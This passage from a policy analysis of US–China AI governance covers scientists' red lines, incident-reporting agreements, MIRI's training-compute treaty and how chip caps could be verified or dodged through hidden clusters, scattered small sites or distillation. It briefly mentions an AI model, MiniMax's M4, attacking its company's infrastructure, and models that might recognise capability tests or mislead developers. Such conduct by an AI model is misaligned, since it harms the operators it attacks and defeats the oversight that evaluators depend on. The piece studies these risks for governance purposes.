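Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on limits based on what a model can do. In March 2024, they signed a statement with five red lines in Beijing, at one of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The signatories were senior researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Under the statement, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. AI systems also should not be able to mislead their developers or regulators about whether they could do any of these things.

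The scientists also called on governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. China still has no such register. The statement is good evidence that respected Chinese scientists support oversight of AI development, but they signed as individuals and could not commit their government.

The red lines would be difficult to enforce as written. The attack by MiniMax's M4 on the company's own infrastructure seems close to the line on cyberattacks, but the statement includes no test for whether the model crossed it and no consequence if it did. Like other capability thresholds, the red lines also depend on tests that come late in training and that a model might recognise as tests.

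Looser proposals would set only common procedures. Graylin and colleagues describe one from the Shanghai conference in July 2026, based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that Washington and Moscow signed in 1972. American and Soviet warships had been following and harassing each other at close range. The agreement set rules for manoeuvring and signalling, but did not limit how many ships either navy could build. Graylin thinks the precedent matters because the two countries expected to remain adversaries.

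An AI version would give both governments the same categories of incident, the same reporting form and the same thresholds for urgency. The incident channel agreed by Trump and Xi still lacks these definitions. The two countries' evaluators could also use shared tests and recognise each other's results. The countries could keep different laws as long as they could understand each other's reports.

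Several of Graylin's contacts in Shanghai also suggested, unprompted, an international standard for safety tests modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The comparison can mislead because MIRI uses the same agency as a model for a different purpose, counting chips and monitoring data centres. A Chinese official could support an "IAEA for AI" that writes test standards but oppose one that sends inspectors.

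| Design | What it limits | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Training compute, chips and research | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval from 10^22 |
| ControlAI's licences | Training compute, data centres and some abilities | Licence above 10^25 FLOP |
| Scientists' red lines | Dangerous abilities | No model should cross them; no penalty specified |
| Shared tests and incident reports | Nothing | Common definitions and procedures |

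MIRI's plan for reaching its ban starts with measures near the bottom of this table. In the early stages, before the ban, the two countries would promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, set up secure channels, and confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems once a year. They would also notify each other before training runs above an agreed size. Advance notice would be a modest first step toward limiting training, since it would not stop any run, but both governments would first need national rules requiring companies to report planned runs to them.

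### How to check a cap

Verifying that each party is keeping the agreement would begin with a register of AI chips. MIRI's proposed treaty would give countries 120 days to list every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would cover each cluster's location, connections and chips, with serial numbers where available. Companies could still own the chips, but would have to keep them in facilities open to inspection and give two weeks' notice before moving them.

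A register misses any owner who does not declare his chips. This could be a particular problem in China, because the technical body would pass all its information to Washington. Anyone who declared smuggled Nvidia chips would in effect be confessing to the government whose export controls he had evaded. An amnesty would probably be necessary.

The next step is to look for undeclared chips, which governments could do by comparing the register with sales records, electricity use and satellite images. The search is easier because a few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. But China is building its own supply chain, and Washington would have to rely on Chinese records or its own spies to count Huawei's chips.

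The size of cluster that inspectors need to find depends on the cap. An H100 using 8-bit numbers, which roughly double its speed, performs about 10^15 operations per second at half of its peak. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could therefore reach MIRI's limit in:

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

The table shows the same calculation for other clusters and for a cap of 10^26. The middle column shows how easily Scher and colleagues judged that governments could find a site of each size.

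| Hidden H100s | Difficulty of finding them | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very difficult | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably feasible | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A single hidden site that intelligence agencies might never notice could defeat a training cap of 10^24 FLOP. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the agencies could concentrate on sites with several thousand chips or more. The looser cap would be much easier to verify, but it would allow models trained with a hundred times more compute. This trade-off probably matters more to Beijing than to MIRI, since it determines how many sites in China foreign inspectors would want to enter.

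Inspectors would then have to check whether the declared chips are training models or only running existing ones, which companies could still do. Training on a large cluster normally requires the chips to exchange far more data than running a model does. Inspectors could require slow connections between the chips, measure their power use, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether they get the same result.

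These methods may work less well for some later training techniques than for those of 2025. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use. The chips are also not yet secure enough for remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect secure mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were off.

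MIRI would also allow lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. This would make the treaty easier to accept, but a government planning to cheat would probably do so at these sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a possible solution, in which an AI system examines secret data and gives inspectors only a harmless final result. The paper estimates that such tools are one to four years away. Both governments would also have to trust the AI system.

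If one country suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a "challenge inspection". The other country would have 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, inspectors could watch it and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. Someone could still delete files within a day, though hiding thousands of chips would be much harder.

The larger weakness is that the council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. The United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies when it most wanted an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI based this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

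People who work on a secret project may be the best source of information about it. Treaty members would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, offer them and their families asylum, and cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a breach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year, sooner than most technical methods.

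That seems optimistic for China. An engineer who told a foreign body about a secret state project could face prosecution, and asylum is useful only to someone who can leave with their family. MIRI would also let a researcher's own government supervise interviews, ostensibly to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but few people would report their government with an official in the room. The mechanisms paper suggests interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety, which is better.

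### Efficient training, scattered chips and published weights

Training would keep becoming more efficient even if regulators had perfect records of every large cluster. On 16 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about two years. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds a year, the same chips could train one in eight months after one year of progress, less than three months after two, and less than one month after three. The technical body could keep lowering the threshold, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

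MIRI's treaty would therefore also restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. Scher and colleagues call the research ban regrettable but necessary. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. A small group working on a new method with ordinary hardware would be much harder to detect.

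Beijing would probably find these clauses harder to accept than the compute limit. Chinese laboratories have made up for their lack of chips by training models more efficiently, and they would have to stop improving those methods. The ban on better chips would also leave Huawei about two generations behind Nvidia for as long as the treaty lasted. China could buy chips from other members, but every sale of chip-making equipment would need American consent. A treaty that Washington presented as a safety measure would therefore prolong the dependence that Beijing has spent years trying to end.

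Existing models make the research ban harder to enforce. When MIRI published the treaty in November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that that summer's models could do research well enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much. That assumption no longer holds, as Anthropic now sets a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. Inspectors would have to know what permitted models are being used for, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring use is much harder and might become impossible as models improve.

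A developer could also spread a run over many small sites. One hundred sites with 15 H100s each would all be below MIRI's registration limit, but together they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight days at full efficiency, or 39 days if slow connections cut their speed by four-fifths. This would be illegal, because the treaty counts chips that work on the same task as one cluster wherever they are. But inspectors would have to discover that 100 apparently unrelated server rooms belonged together.

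A licensing system has a similar gap if it counts each model separately. Under ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a company could train ten specialist models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, none of which would need a training licence on its own, then combine their abilities through distillation. The regulator would need to include the specialists' compute in the final model's total. V4-Pro already raises the same counting problem under European rules.

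A treaty could not recall published weights, such as those of Kimi K3 and V4-Pro. MIRI accepts this and proposes only to prevent large amounts of further training. Yet 16 undeclared H100s would exceed its proposed limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, so even a small group could break the rule. A future limit on training could also achieve less the longer Chinese and American companies keep publishing stronger models.

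### Enforcing a treaty inside China

ControlAI's licensing plan relies on independent national regulators. *A Narrow Path* would likewise protect them from political decisions and let them close projects, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. Critics of the plan doubt that China would create an independent regulator. Chinese regulators answer to ministries and party leaders, who also want the AI industry to grow. An official who found that a favoured laboratory had broken the limit could expect pressure to overlook the violation.

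Regulators' dependence on the leadership can also make them powerful. In November 2020 they stopped Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. Chinese officials can clearly overrule a large technology company when the leadership wants them to, but the case gives no reason to expect them to do so otherwise.

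Local governments are another weak point because mayors and provincial leaders compete for investment, and a successful AI laboratory or large data centre brings jobs and prestige. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Compliance improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. A training limit would probably need central inspectors from the start.

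China could monitor training largely through existing institutions. Beijing could use service registration and the export rules to make companies report their training compute, and state-owned grid companies could report unusually large electricity use. Many technology companies also have party committees, which could pass on information about secret training runs if Beijing made this part of their job.

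China would need new rules for models that companies keep in-house and for training that Chinese companies do abroad, but it could build on its existing regulators. If the leadership decided to enforce a limit, China could probably control its private laboratories at least as well as the United States could control its own. No US federal law requires a licence for training, and companies there can challenge orders in court.

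None of this would reassure Washington about a secret project run by the Chinese state. The CAC cannot check the leaders it serves, and a party committee that reports a hidden training run to Beijing doesn't help if Beijing ordered the run. China would have similar doubts about an American military project. Access for foreign inspectors therefore matters more to a treaty than the independence of the domestic regulator. MIRI's treaty reflects this by asking each country only to create or empower an agency and leaving much of the checking to the other side.

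China's civil nuclear industry offers an encouraging but limited precedent for international inspection. IAEA inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that are not politically independent. But China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so it chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection and keeps its weapons programme closed. An AI treaty on the same terms would exempt the sites that most worry the US government.

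Beijing would also have less reason to comply once Huawei could supply Chinese laboratories and a breach no longer threatened their access to chips. To prevent countries from leaving once they are strong enough, MIRI would require them to give 12 months' notice and to remove or destroy their large clusters and chip-making equipment. A great power that had decided to leave would be unlikely to comply. The United States might also leave. In 2019 it withdrew from an open-ended treaty with Moscow on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations.

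### The official forums

The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, is the main international body China has created for AI. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, reportedly including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Graylin and colleagues describe its purpose as building infrastructure and skills, mostly in developing countries. At the conference that opened the next day, Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years and new cooperation centres with South-East Asian and African countries.

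This programme includes no mandate to limit training. A cap adopted by the members would have little effect on the race, because the United States is not a member and China is the only reported member with leading frontier laboratories. The organization could still help spread common tests or incident forms that Washington and Beijing had already agreed on. Graylin recommends that Western countries take part as observers or in technical work, partly because a boycott would leave China to set the agenda for developing countries.

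The United Nations includes both China and the United States but has no more authority over training. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to the subject. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, promoted a fund to give poorer countries skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 1,500 governments and organisations submitted views beforehand. Most non-government groups put safety first, while governments prioritised building capacity. Many governments are evidently more worried about their own lack of compute than about how much others have.

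On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The framework could include a limit on training if governments wanted one, but his call gives no UN body the power to impose it. A binding limit would need a treaty or a decision by the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Four days earlier, Trump had told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.
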